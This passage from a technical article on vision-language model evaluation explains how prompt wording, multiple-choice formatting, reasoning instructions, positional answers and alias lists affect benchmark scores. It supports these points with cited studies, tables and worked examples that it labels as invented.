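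A length limit can also be too tight. The prompt "Answer in one word or number" scored lower than "Give only the final short answer" on all six benchmarks in the study. The gap was 9.4 points on ST-VQA but only 0.7 on the machine-generated half of ChartQA, probably because many signs and names in ST-VQA have more than one word, so a model that follows the instruction has to cut the answer short.

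For the other models the changes were smaller. Ye and colleagues measured them with the flip rate, the share of questions whose mark changes when the prompt changes:

flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / number of questions

The change in the score counts the same questions with opposite signs:

score change = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / number of questions

The next table gives both for two models, averaged over the seven wordings.

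| Benchmark | Gemma3 flip rate | Gemma3 score change | InternVL3 flip rate | InternVL3 score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 6.3% | −2.4 | 2.9% | +0.3 |
| TextVQA | 6.7% | −2.6 | 3.7% | +0.6 |
| DocVQA | 20.4% | −16.8 | 8.5% | −6.8 |
| InfographicVQA | 29.4% | −14.8 | 15.7% | −8.8 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7.1% | −1.5 | 5.4% | −1.5 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 3.1% | −1.3 | 1.8% | −0.5 |

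The flip rates range from 1.8% to 29.4%. A score can stay steady despite many flips, because they partly cancel out. On the human-written half of ChartQA, InternVL3 has a flip rate of 5.4% and a score change of −1.5, so about 3.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 2% went from wrong to right. The set of questions the model gets wrong would therefore change somewhat with each rewording.

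The high flip rates on DocVQA and InfographicVQA should be read with more caution. Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.1 on InfographicVQA in the main results, but no more than 65.1 under any of the seven rewordings, even those that closely resemble the base prompt. Since the score dropped under every rewording, the wording alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Both benchmarks also use ANLS, so the number of flips depends on the similarity at which an answer starts to count as right.

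One possible explanation is that Ye and colleagues describe their base prompt inconsistently. They write that all models received the LLaVA-1.5 sentence, but they list a different base prompt, which ends "Give a short exact answer only." If the main results came from the LLaVA-1.5 sentence and not the listed prompt, then every reworded prompt differs from the baseline by more than it appears to.

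### Separating the model's changes from the scorer's

A lower score after a prompt is reworded can mean that the model answered worse or that it gave an equally good answer in a form the scorer rejected. Ye and colleagues tried to separate the two by scoring the same answers twice. Their saved results lacked some reference answers for some questions, so they calculated one score from the original files and another after restoring the full lists. For example, a question about drinks might have the references "soda" and "coca cola", with only "soda" in the saved file. If a new prompt changes the model's answer from "soda" to "coca cola", the new answer gets credit only in the second score.

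Averaged over four models and six benchmarks, the official score fell by 6.7 points when they rewrote the instruction, and the score with full references fell by 2.8. With the two variants they call changes of context, the official score fell by 4.7 points, but the score with full references rose by 0.5. They conclude that rewriting the instruction changes the model's answer, while changing the context mostly affects whether the scorer accepts it.

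The numbers are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The two context variants also change the instruction, ending with "Answer in one word or number" and "Give only the final short answer", so the contrast is between two groups of instructions. The paper also reports falls of 9.5 to 11.9 points in the full-reference score for four types of answer, which is hard to reconcile with an average fall of 2.8 and a rise of 0.5. The full-reference score is a string comparison, so it can miss a correct answer that no annotator typed. Ye and colleagues claim only that the scores are unstable, and write that their rewordings don't isolate the wording of an answer from the model's behaviour on the task.

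Comparing two scores for the same answers is still useful, and it works better when the second score comes from a person or a judge model.

### When the instruction changes the answer itself

Other experiments show directly that the requested form can change what a model gets right. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice form. For example, "What is the person near the garbage bin wearing?" becomes "Is the person near the garbage bin wearing a coat?" or the original question with four options. A language model rewrote 10,000 questions from GQA and 300 from V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs.

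They then measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the model's output. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the part of the image containing the object the question asked about received 19% of the attention for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple-choice questions. On V* the share fell by about half.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues took GQA questions that a model had answered correctly in open form and asked them again in yes/no and multiple-choice form. Every model they tested, including Gemma3 and GLM-4.1V, got at least one of the new versions wrong for more than 15% of the questions. Some of these failures are due to faulty rewriting. Human checkers found wrong answers attached to about 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5% of the multiple-choice versions, which together would explain more than half of a 15% loss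 in the worst case. The test also leaves out questions that became easier in the new forms, because it includes only those the model first got right.

Lower attention to the image doesn't prove that a model is missing information, because the question may require less attention. Fan and colleagues therefore raised attention on the relevant part of the image towards its open-ended level and asked the questions again. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA in both constrained forms, and on V* by 2.0 points for yes/no questions and 2.9 for multiple choice. This is good evidence that lower attention is one cause of the errors, but the gains are too small next to a loss of 15% to establish the paper's stronger claim that it is the main cause.

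Rephrasing the question changed the model's attention about three times as much as changing only the instruction after it. For example, turning "What colour is the helmet?" into "Is the helmet blue?" would change the model's attention more than adding "Answer with a single word".

Telling a model what to leave out of its answer can have a large effect on accuracy. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) tested how well MedGemma, a medical model, sorted microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt requested the three likeliest types with probabilities. Another requested a probability for all nine and forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Accuracy under the second prompt was 14.8 points lower on 10,004 images and 13.4 points lower on 7,180 images from another medical centre.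 Removing the prohibition but still requesting all nine probabilities raised accuracy by about 19 points on both sets. The number of types requested made no detectable difference.

Developers write prohibitions like that one to get output that a program can read. The task differs from short-answer VQA, where the model does give an answer, and how much the prohibition hurt performance varied widely between models. Still, the result is a reason to ask for the desired output and use few prohibitions.

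An answer format can also require a skill that the question doesn't test. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) kept the images, questions and alternatives the same and changed only how the model had to write its answer. Accuracy changed by 48.5 points on a task where guessing would score 11.1%. Models did badly when they had to write a position as pixel coordinates. When the prompt gave the coordinates and asked which object was there, the drop was only 3.5 points and not statistically significant. The format also affected which model scored higher. An older model led a newer one by 39 points with pixel coordinates, but the newer one led by 54 points with coordinates scaled to the size of the image. Asking for "left" or "right" instead of a name is a milder case of the same problem.

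### Multiple choice as a way out

Multiple choice seems to avoid the matching problem, because the prompt lists the possible answers, the model replies with a letter, and the program compares one character. Liu and colleagues wrote the standard instruction for this too: "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly."

However, the way the options appear on the page affects the result. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five benchmarks. They varied three details that have nothing to do with the question:

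- the labels, which were capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals
- the mark beside each label, which was a colon, a dot, one bracket or two
- the separator between options, which was a line break, a comma or a semicolon

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats. They also rotated the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first or last one. The models' rankings still changed often. On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions about photographs, LLaVA-OneVision came second from last with labels like "(a)" on separate lines, and first with labels like "A." separated by commas. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats.

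Much of the accuracy loss came from how models split text into chunks called tokens. Some models treat the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" as one token, so they must answer "A" although "A" never appears on its own in the prompt. In formats where this happened, average accuracy was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 lower for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 lower for Qwen2-VL, but 0.9 points higher for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma-3, which always keeps the letter separate, varied least. The widely used benchmarks MMMU and MMMU-Pro use the "(A)" style.

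The largest swings in accuracy occurred in older models, but later models still show smaller ones. On V*, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% and beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 formats. A lead of two or three points on a multiple-choice benchmark could therefore come from formatting details such as brackets.

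The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy, by up to 15% in *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), which tried 61 prompts on ten models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of the prompts were deliberately odd, such as one that tells the model to act as a careless student, so this figure overstates the effect of ordinary rewording. The simplest prompt usually scored a little above the average over all the prompts, leaving out the extremes, for the open models, but below it for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore favour one of these groups.

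A list of options also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model can pick a plausible option without looking at the image. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo the questions from a visual-illusion benchmark without the images. It scored 39.6%, compared with 29.1% for random guessing. On motion illusions it scored 88%, presumably because it could guess that nothing in a still image really moves.

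Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had a judge model score the free answers. They compared the model rankings with and without options using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 on V*, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. The judge model may have made mistakes, and seven models is a small sample. Even so, multiple-choice results are a poor substitute for short-answer results on some benchmarks, and rewriting a short-answer benchmark as multiple choice would replace one source of scoring error with another.

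### The cost of answering at once

A single-word answer leaves no room for written reasoning, so a format instruction might lower accuracy by making the model answer too soon. Any such loss is hard to measure because models don't always follow the instruction. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight language models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. They therefore compared requested answers, where the prompt asked for the answer alone, with forced answers, where the researchers began the model's reply and cut it off after a few words.

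For the most accurate of the 36 models tested, step-by-step reasoning was 2.7 points more accurate than answering briefly on request, and 16.0 points more accurate than answering under a hard length limit. At least for this model, the limit lowered accuracy about 13 points more than the request did.

In tests with images, models that answer directly are often at least as accurate as models that reason first. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that direct answers were more accurate than step-by-step ones on ChartQA and two other visual benchmarks. *ActionLens* (2026) found the same for two Qwen3.5 models on 1,194 questions about actions, although reasoning modestly helped InternVL3.5-4B. On the illusions of Hou and colleagues, asking for reasoning changed average accuracy by a point or less.

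| Task | Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts (ChartQA) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 79.2 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| Actions | Qwen3.5-4B | 60.4 | 58.2 |
| Illusions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| Illusions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 54.9 |

Reasoning had larger effects on some kinds of question than the averages show. In the action test, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 33.6% to 40.8% on questions about where a person is looking, but lowered it from 66.8% to 51.6% on questions about interactions.

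Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* They found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted objects in photographs no more accurately when it first reasoned in at most 120 words than when it answered directly. When they blocked the model's access to the image while it wrote, its direct answers were no less accurate, which suggests that it had already taken what it needed from the image while processing the question. Its reasoned answers got worse, because it was still using the image as it wrote. For a simple count, the model may therefore have little left to work out by the time it starts to answer.

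Most of these are small open models, and the results don't carry over to questions that need several steps of arithmetic. Ariel and colleagues note that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a format instruction controls only what the models write at the end.

Long answers are harder to score because the program has to find the answer in the text. *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. Under strict extraction rules, the model got 185 right when it answered directly and 169 when it reasoned first. On the 262 questions where the program could extract an answer from every version of the response, the model did slightly better when it reasoned first. Much of the apparent drop in accuracy from reasoning therefore came from answers the program couldn't extract, although those 262 questions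 may also have been easier.

If a prompt asks for reasoning, the scoring method must also let the model write it before scoring the answer. Some programs score only the probability that the model gives each option letter as its next token, without using any text it writes. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests what happens when such a program adds "Let me think step by step." to the prompt and still scores the next token. The model has not reasoned yet, and an option letter is no longer the natural thing to write next. An evaluation that needs reasoning should let the model write it and then ask for the short answer on a final marked line, as EvalScope does.

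### A procedure for choosing the instruction

Evaluators should use the instruction prescribed by the benchmark's makers or its usual evaluation script, and keep it the same for every model compared. For most short-answer benchmarks this is the LLaVA-1.5 sentence, "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." If there is no standard, they should write an instruction that fits the reference answers. "One word or number" suits counts but not shop names, which can be several words long, and an instruction for prices should specify whether to include the currency sign. Evaluators should also record the exact text, including any "Answer:" after the question and, for multiple choice, the labels, brackets and separators.

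It is then worth testing three or more wordings on a few hundred questions that aren't part of the final test. This will catch failures like Qwen2.5-VL's 25.8, but it is a poor way to find the best prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the best option format for each model on one small benchmark and used it on others. On A-OKVQA, three models that had done very badly with the standard format gained 40 to 65 points. On the other benchmarks, the average change was about a point or less in either direction.

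Small differences in score between prompt wordings are mostly noise when the test set is small. If a new wording changes the marks on 6% of 300 questions, only 18 marks change. Suppose 12 of them go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The score falls by 2 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so a difference of that size is no reason to prefer one wording.

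The next step is to have a person or a judge model mark the same answers by meaning, and to compare the change in that judged score with the change in the official one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) follows this approach for text models. It varies the prompt and scores with a judge model, because rule-based scoring often fails when an answer leaves the expected format. The judge should mark all the answers in the sample, including those that the official rule accepted, so that false positives show up too. An invented example gives the two patterns to look for:

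| Wording | Official score | Judged score |
|---|---|---|
| "using a single word or phrase" | 78 | 85 |
| "Provide a brief, exact answer." | 61 | 84 |
| "Answer in one word or number." | 71 | 76 |

With the second wording, the official score falls by 17 points and the judged score by 1, so the model is still answering correctly and the scorer is rejecting the form of its answers. A stricter instruction or a better matching rule will fix this. With the third wording, the official score falls by 7 points and the judged score by 9, so the answers themselves are worse, perhaps because the model is cutting names short. Changing the matching rule will not fix this.

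A published result should give the official score under the standard instruction and the range of scores under the other wordings. Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of scores and averages the rest. For Qwen2.5-VL's seven TextVQA scores, this removes 25.8 and 89.2 and gives 80.1, compared with a plain mean of 73.7. The trimmed mean is a more stable measure of typical performance, but it leaves out the one wording on which the model failed, which is what a developer most needs to know.

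It also helps to save the model's complete output before any program trims or normalises it, along with the prompt and the limit on answer length. *ActionLens* used a limit of 16 tokens for direct answers, which is enough for a letter but can cut off a sentence before it reaches the answer. With the raw text, a developer can apply a new matching rule or a judge model to old answers without running the model again, and can tell a wrong answer from one that the limit cut short.

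## Asking for a position instead of a name

A name and a position can both correctly answer a question about a person. Suppose a photograph shows two well-known people, the question is "Who is taller?" and the reference answer is "left". If the model gives the name of the person on the left, it has picked the right person, but exact match and containment both give it zero. Asking for a single word doesn't prevent this, because the model can still answer with a surname.

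"Left" is a positional label, an answer that identifies a person or thing by its place in the image. *KVQA* (Shah, Mishra and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 183,007 questions about people in 24,602 photographs from Wikipedia, uses such labels. One question, about a photograph of Serena and Venus Williams, is "Who among the people in the image is the eldest?" The reference answer is "Person in the left". Venus is the elder sister, so "Venus Williams" is also correct, but it doesn't match the reference.

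Other questions in the same dataset have names as references. For a photograph of Hillary Clinton with the actor Aamir Khan, the question is "Who is to the left of Hillary Clinton?" and the reference is "Aamir Khan". The word "who" therefore doesn't indicate which kind of answer will be scored as correct.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 100 photographs, each of two well-known people, and every reference answer is "left" or "right". A model picks the correct person in 90 of them. It answers with a position 60 times, 54 of them correctly, and with a name 40 times, 36 of them correctly.

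| Scoring | Positions marked right | Names marked right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 54% |
| Exact match after turning names into positions | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Exact match on new answers, after asking for "left" or "right" only | 88 of 100 | no names given | 88% |

Of the 46 answers that exact match counts as errors, 36 (78%) name the right person. A developer who read only the official score would conclude that the model often can't tell which of two people is taller.

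The second row uses the same answers. The scorer uses a list of who stands where in each photograph to replace each name with "left" or "right" before comparing. The third row needs new answers because the developer changed the prompt.

The mismatch can also rank models in the wrong order. A weaker model that always answers with a position and picks the right person in 80 photographs would score 80% under exact match. It would lead the first model by 26 points, although it is wrong twice as often.

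### What the instruction changes besides the match

The new instruction raises the score from 54% to 88%, but nearly all of that gain comes from answer matching. The better comparison is the share of photographs in which the model picks the right person, which is 90% and 88% with and without the instruction. That difference of two questions out of 100 could be noise or the net result of larger changes in opposite directions.

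When a question asks for a position, the model no longer has to name anyone. If it correctly picks out the taller person but mistakes them for someone else, the name it gives will be wrong but the position will be right. How much this raises accuracy depends on the question. "Who is taller?" can be answered with a position without recognising anyone. "Who is the eldest?" may still require recognition, because a model that recognises the Williams sisters can recall their ages, while one that doesn't has to guess from their faces.

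The instruction also adds a step, since the model must work out which side the person it chose is on. A model that would have written "Venus Williams" can write "right" when Venus is on the left.

The third change is a guessing floor. When only two answers are allowed, a model that knows nothing gets about half of them right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then

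score = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × score − 1

For a score of 88%, k is 76%. With n equally likely options, the general formula is

corrected score = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 88% in photographs of three people would become 82%.

Without the instruction, the model could also have written "I can't tell" or named someone who isn't in the picture, so the floor was lower and harder to calculate. If it still always chose one of the two people, the same correction turns the 90% into 80%. With two options the correction doubles every difference, so the gap between the two conditions grows from 2 points to 4 but is no more certain.

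The correction assumes that the model guesses "left" and "right" equally often. If it answers "left" whenever it is unsure, it answers more than half of those questions correctly when most of their reference answers are "left", and fewer than half when most are "right".

Small tests also need a margin around the chance score. On 100 two-way questions, guessing gives a score between 40% and 60% more than 95% of the time. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tests robot-control models by having them place a cube on one of two pictures, and treats a score as different from chance only if it lies outside the range expected from guessing.

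### Whose left, and in which words

When a person faces the camera, their left hand is on the viewer's right, so "Who is to the left of Hillary Clinton?" could mean the viewer's left or Clinton's own. Shah and colleagues asked their annotators to list the people in each photograph from left to right, which suggests that the reference answers use the viewer's left.

A benchmark can specify the point of view in the question. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (2025) uses separate templates for the viewer's left and right and for those of a person in the picture. From the viewer's side, the question is whether one thing is to the left or right of another. From the person's side, the question begins "If you are" that person "in the image" and then asks what is "to your left or right". *SD-VLM* (2025) includes "from the viewer's perspective" in one of its templates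 but not in two paraphrases of the same question.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that models use the camera's viewpoint when the question is ambiguous. If a benchmark's reference answers use the pictured person's left instead, its scorer will repeatedly mark such a model wrong, and the model will appear unable to tell left from right.

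Cui and colleagues also warn about mirrored images, such as selfies from a front camera. Mirroring swaps left and right in the viewer's frame, so a stored answer of "left" becomes wrong, while a name stays correct.

The wording of a position causes mismatches too. Mañas and colleagues list "on the right" against "right" among their false negatives, as answers to "Where is the hydrant?" The original VQA normalisation deletes "the" and leaves "on right", which still doesn't match. KVQA's longer reference, "Person in the left", is harder to match, and "left", "the left one" and "person on the left" all fail.

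Looser scores don't help. When the reference answer is "Person in the left", ANLS gives the correct answer "left" a score of 0 and the wrong answer "person in the right" 0.79. Scores based on similarity of meaning tend to treat "left" and "right" as similar, and Mañas and colleagues found that they agreed with human raters less well than VQA accuracy did.

A simple rule handles most of these cases. The scorer looks for "left" and "right" as whole words and accepts the answer if it contains the correct one and not the other. A human reviewer should check any answer that contains both, such as "the right answer is the man on the left". Photographs of three people need more accepted terms, since "center", "middle", "second from left" and "second from right" all describe the same person.

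### How well models and people use positions

People agree less about positions than one might expect. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed a yellow star in each of the 81 cells of a nine-by-nine grid in turn and asked where it was. There were nine possible answers, from "top left" to "bottom right", and the reference assigned each one a three-by-three block of cells. Eight people judged each image. Their answers matched the reference only 73% of the time, and their agreement with one another was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's.

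Most of the mismatch comes from how narrowly people define "center" from side to side. They divided the image into three equal bands from top to bottom, as the reference does, but they called only the middle column "center" and gave the rest to left and right. This affects two of the nine columns, or 22% of the cells, which is most of the 27% counted as wrong.

The models scored lower. The best two, Molmo-O and Qwen2-VL, reached 62% and 61% on single shapes of this kind, where guessing gives 11%. But they rarely swapped left with right, so many of their errors were also about the boundaries between positions. A question about two people side by side avoids this problem because one of them is always further left. The boundary matters again when the reference answer is "Person in the center", as in one of KVQA's questions about a group photograph.

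Choosing between left and right is easier than choosing among nine regions, but models still make mistakes. Cui and colleagues tested five small open models on 383 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark whose questions include whether one object is to the left or right of another. They asked each question about the original image and about its mirror image. A model that identifies the layout correctly should give opposite answers for the two images. The last column is calculated from their counts of the questions each model answered correctly for both images.

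| Model | Right on the original | Same answer to the mirror image | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 19.8% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 8.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 6.3% | 89.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 87.5% |

InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have almost the same accuracy, but their errors differ. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives the same answer to an image and its reflection nearly half the time, so one of the two answers is right whatever the image shows. InternVL3-2B does this less often. On about one question in six, it answers both versions wrongly, so its answer changes when the image is reflected but has the sides reversed.

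Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fixed answer is usually "left". It gave that answer to 71.0% of the questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. We can calculate from these figures that its overall accuracy of 73.1% combines about 96% accuracy on questions whose answer was "left" with about 52% on those whose answer was "right".

Cui and colleagues traced the left-right answers to the position code, the signal that the image-processing part of the model uses to locate each patch of the image. In three of the models, they mirrored this code without changing the pixels. The models then gave the answer they would give for the mirrored image on 84.3% to 93.2% of the questions, although other rearrangements of the code also changed many answers. When they removed the horizontal part of the code, accuracy in the three models they tested fell to between 48.0% and 50.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" on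 99.2% of the questions. A score near 50% can therefore come from a model that almost always gives the same answer as well as from one that guesses at random.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested ten models with pairs of questions designed to expose fixed answers. For the location swap, they exchange the positions of two objects and keep the question. For the role reversal, they keep the image and turn "Is X to the left or right of Y?" into the same question about Y and X. Both changes reverse the correct answer, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. These are results for four of the models on What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs of household objects:

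| Model | Accuracy | Both right, role reversal | Both right, location swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 84.5% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.9% | 81.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B is wrong on about 11% of single questions. If every error fell in a different pair, about 22% of the pairs would fail, and 21.7% of the location-swap pairs did. So when it gets one version wrong, it nearly always gets the other right, usually because it gives the same answer to both. The other three models show the same pattern. Similarly, when Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in questions their models had got wrong, the models gave the same answer as before in 64% to 93% of cases.

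Text-only models give the clearest example of a fixed answer. Song and colleagues described the same scenes in words to Vicuna models, the language models inside some versions of LLaVA. On simple drawn scenes, these models nearly always answered "left" or "above". Their accuracy was 50%, and they scored 0% on both kinds of pair.

These models are all small, and larger ones probably do better. On the drawn scenes, five of the ten already had perfect scores on single questions and on pairs. Large models can still fail when the people are hard to see. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) includes a photograph of a hilltop town with two people only a few pixels tall on a road below it. When asked which side of the other person a woman with a backpack was on, GPT-6 Sol answered "right". After software let it zoom in three times, it correctly answered "left". This is a single example, but it suggests that the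 model first failed because it had trouble finding the two people.

### How large the effect is

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of asking for a position instead of a name by asking the same questions about the same photographs both ways. The size of that effect is therefore inferred from separate results on position.

The loss from mismatched names equals the share of answers that are names multiplied by the share of those names that are correct. In the worked example, this is 40% × 90%, or 36 points. Developers can measure both shares on their own model by reading a sample of its answers.

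The loss from confusing the sides needs an assumption. Suppose a model picks the right person 90% of the time and reports the wrong side in a share e of the photographs, whether or not it picked the right person. In a photograph of two people, a wrong choice and a wrong side cancel out, so

score = 0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e = 0.9 − 0.8e

The 88% in the worked example corresponds to an e of 2.5%. With the 6.8% error rate that Cui and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-4B, the score would be about 85%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of 9.9% would give 82%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 26.9% would give 68%. These rates include cases in which the model failed to find one of the objects, so they may be too high for images in which two people fill the frame. The calculation also leaves out any gain from not having to name the people.

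A direct experiment would use photographs of people the model can recognise and ask each question three times, once in free form, once with an instruction to give a name, and once with an instruction to answer "left" or "right". A scorer with both the correct names and the correct positions would mark all three sets of answers. A fourth question, such as "Is Venus Williams on the left or the right?", would show how often the model puts a person it recognises on the wrong side.

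### Controls for positional answers

The easiest control is to balance the reference answers, so that half are "left" and half are "right", both overall and for each type of question. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with accuracies of 96% on "left" and 52% on "right", would score about 87% on a benchmark where 80% of the answers were "left" and about 61% on one where 80% were "right". Balancing removes this distortion but not the model's bias, so a result should also include the accuracy for each side.

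Mirroring each image and swapping its reference shows the bias. If the scorer gives credit only when both versions are right, a model that always answers "left" scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Mirroring also reverses any writing in the picture, which can make the image look unnatural or spoil a question about a sign. Kachaev and colleagues avoid this because their two options are separate pictures. They run each of their 1,720 questions with the pictures in both orders, for 3,440 trials. A benchmark with questions about people could do the same with two portraits side by side, although that wouldn't work for comparing heights.

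Asking the opposite question serves a similar purpose when a photograph can't be mirrored or rearranged. A model that answers "left" to "Who is taller?" should answer "right" to "Who is shorter?"

The most direct way to fix the original mismatch is to include both the name and the position in the reference. KVQA's annotators recorded who was in each photograph and in what order, so its makers could have built such a reference. The entry for the Williams sisters would accept "left", "Venus Williams", or another valid form of her name. If an answer gives both a name and a position, they should agree, so "Venus, on the right" would fail or go to a person for checking. Each model could then answer in its usual way without a new instruction, though a model that declines to name people may still need to be asked for a position.

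Answers can use neutral labels instead of names or sides. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about conversations in videos, such as who is speaking or whom a pronoun refers to. Its answer options are labels such as "Player0" and "Player1", and some questions refer to people by coloured marks. For photographs, a program could print "Player 1" and "Player 2" above the two people and ask for one of the labels. The model would then not need to recognise anyone or tell left from right, and it would not matter whether "left" meant the viewer's left or the person's own.

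Du and colleagues show that such labels are practical, but they don't compare them with names or positions, so they don't show that labels make scores more accurate. Labels also alter the image, and the model has to read them and link each one to the right person. With two people, a model that guesses will still be right about 50% of the time. The program should assign the labels at random, because if "Player 1" always stood on the left, the label would indicate position.

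## Scoring answers that are names

A benchmark that accepts names as answers has to recognise the correct ones, and a single stored reference is rarely enough. These pairs show the main difficulties:

| Difficulty | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full and everyday names | Pelé | Edson Arantes do Nascimento |
| Partial names | Serena Williams | Williams |
| Abbreviations | New York City | NYC |
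| Spelling | Muhammad Ali | Mohammed Ali |
| Script | Moscow | Москва |
| Former names | Sun Life Stadium | Joe Robbie Stadium |
| Level of detail, places | Pasadena | Los Angeles County |
| Level of detail, species | white oak | oak |

Exact match marks all eight answers wrong, but they don't all deserve the same score. Most name the same person or place as the reference. "Williams" could mean Serena or Venus. The last two are true but broader than the reference, because the county contains many cities and "oak" covers a whole genus of trees.

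ANLS can score a wrong name higher than a correct one. Sun Life Stadium, a football stadium near Miami, opened as Joe Robbie Stadium. When the reference answer is "Sun Life Stadium", "Joe Robbie Stadium" scores 0.56, while "Sun Devil Stadium", which is in Arizona, scores 0.71.

### Adding aliases to the reference

An alias is another accepted name for the same person, place or thing. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, took aliases from a knowledge base, which is a database of facts about people, places and things. They tested the method on questions in text, but it works the same way for questions about images:

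1. Look up the reference, such as "Sun Life Stadium", in the knowledge base.
2. Copy all the aliases in its entry. For this stadium, the Freebase knowledge base had Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park, Pro Player Stadium, Dolphins Stadium and Land Shark Stadium.
3. Add the aliases to the list of accepted answers.
4. Normalise the model's answer, compare it with every name on the list and keep the best result.

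Si and colleagues applied this to three benchmarks whose answers come from Wikipedia articles:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| References with aliases in the knowledge base | 88.0% | 71.6% | 32.2% |
| Accepted answers per question, before | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Accepted answers per question, after | 14.03 | 13.04 | 5.60 |
| Exact-match score, before | 49.9 | 34.9 | 18.9 |
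| Exact-match score, after | 54.7 | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| Newly accepted answers that were correct, out of 50 | 50 | 48 | 47 |

The score rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are names of people, places or things, and by 0.7 points on SQuAD, where far fewer answers are names. Si and colleagues read 150 of the newly accepted answers and found 145 correct. One debatable case was the answer "Rufus" to a question about who sang a song. The reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and Chaka Khan was the singer in the band Rufus.

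Aliases therefore add few false positives, at least under exact match. The check covered only the answers that the longer lists newly accepted, so it doesn't show how many correct names the lists still missed. That number depends on where the aliases come from. For TriviaQA, Si and colleagues took their aliases from Wikipedia. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, Wikipedia aliases raised the score by 4.8 points and Freebase aliases by 2.4.

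Lists also go out of date. The stadium became Hard Rock Stadium in 2016, after Google had closed Freebase to new entries, so the list above lacks that name. A model that recognises the stadium and gives its newer name would be marked wrong under this method.

Aliases cause more trouble when a program searches for them in running text. Si and colleagues also used them to find passages for training a model, treating a passage as useful if it contained any accepted name. In a sample of 50 such passages for SQuAD, 16 were wrong. For a question about how many groups a study had reclassified, the answer was 3, and the program accepted a passage about plants because it contained "APG III". In another case, Freebase gave "France" as an alias of "Paris".

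Some questions ask for one particular name. For a question about the nickname of Everton football club, the reference answer was "the people's club", but the alias list also included "Everton F. C.", which is not a nickname. Similarly, if a question asks what a sign in a photograph says and the sign reads "Sun Life Stadium", then "Joe Robbie Stadium" is wrong, even though it is a former name of the same stadium. A scorer should use aliases when a question asks who or what is in the picture, and ignore them when it asks for written text, a nickname or a former name.

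### Four levels of leniency

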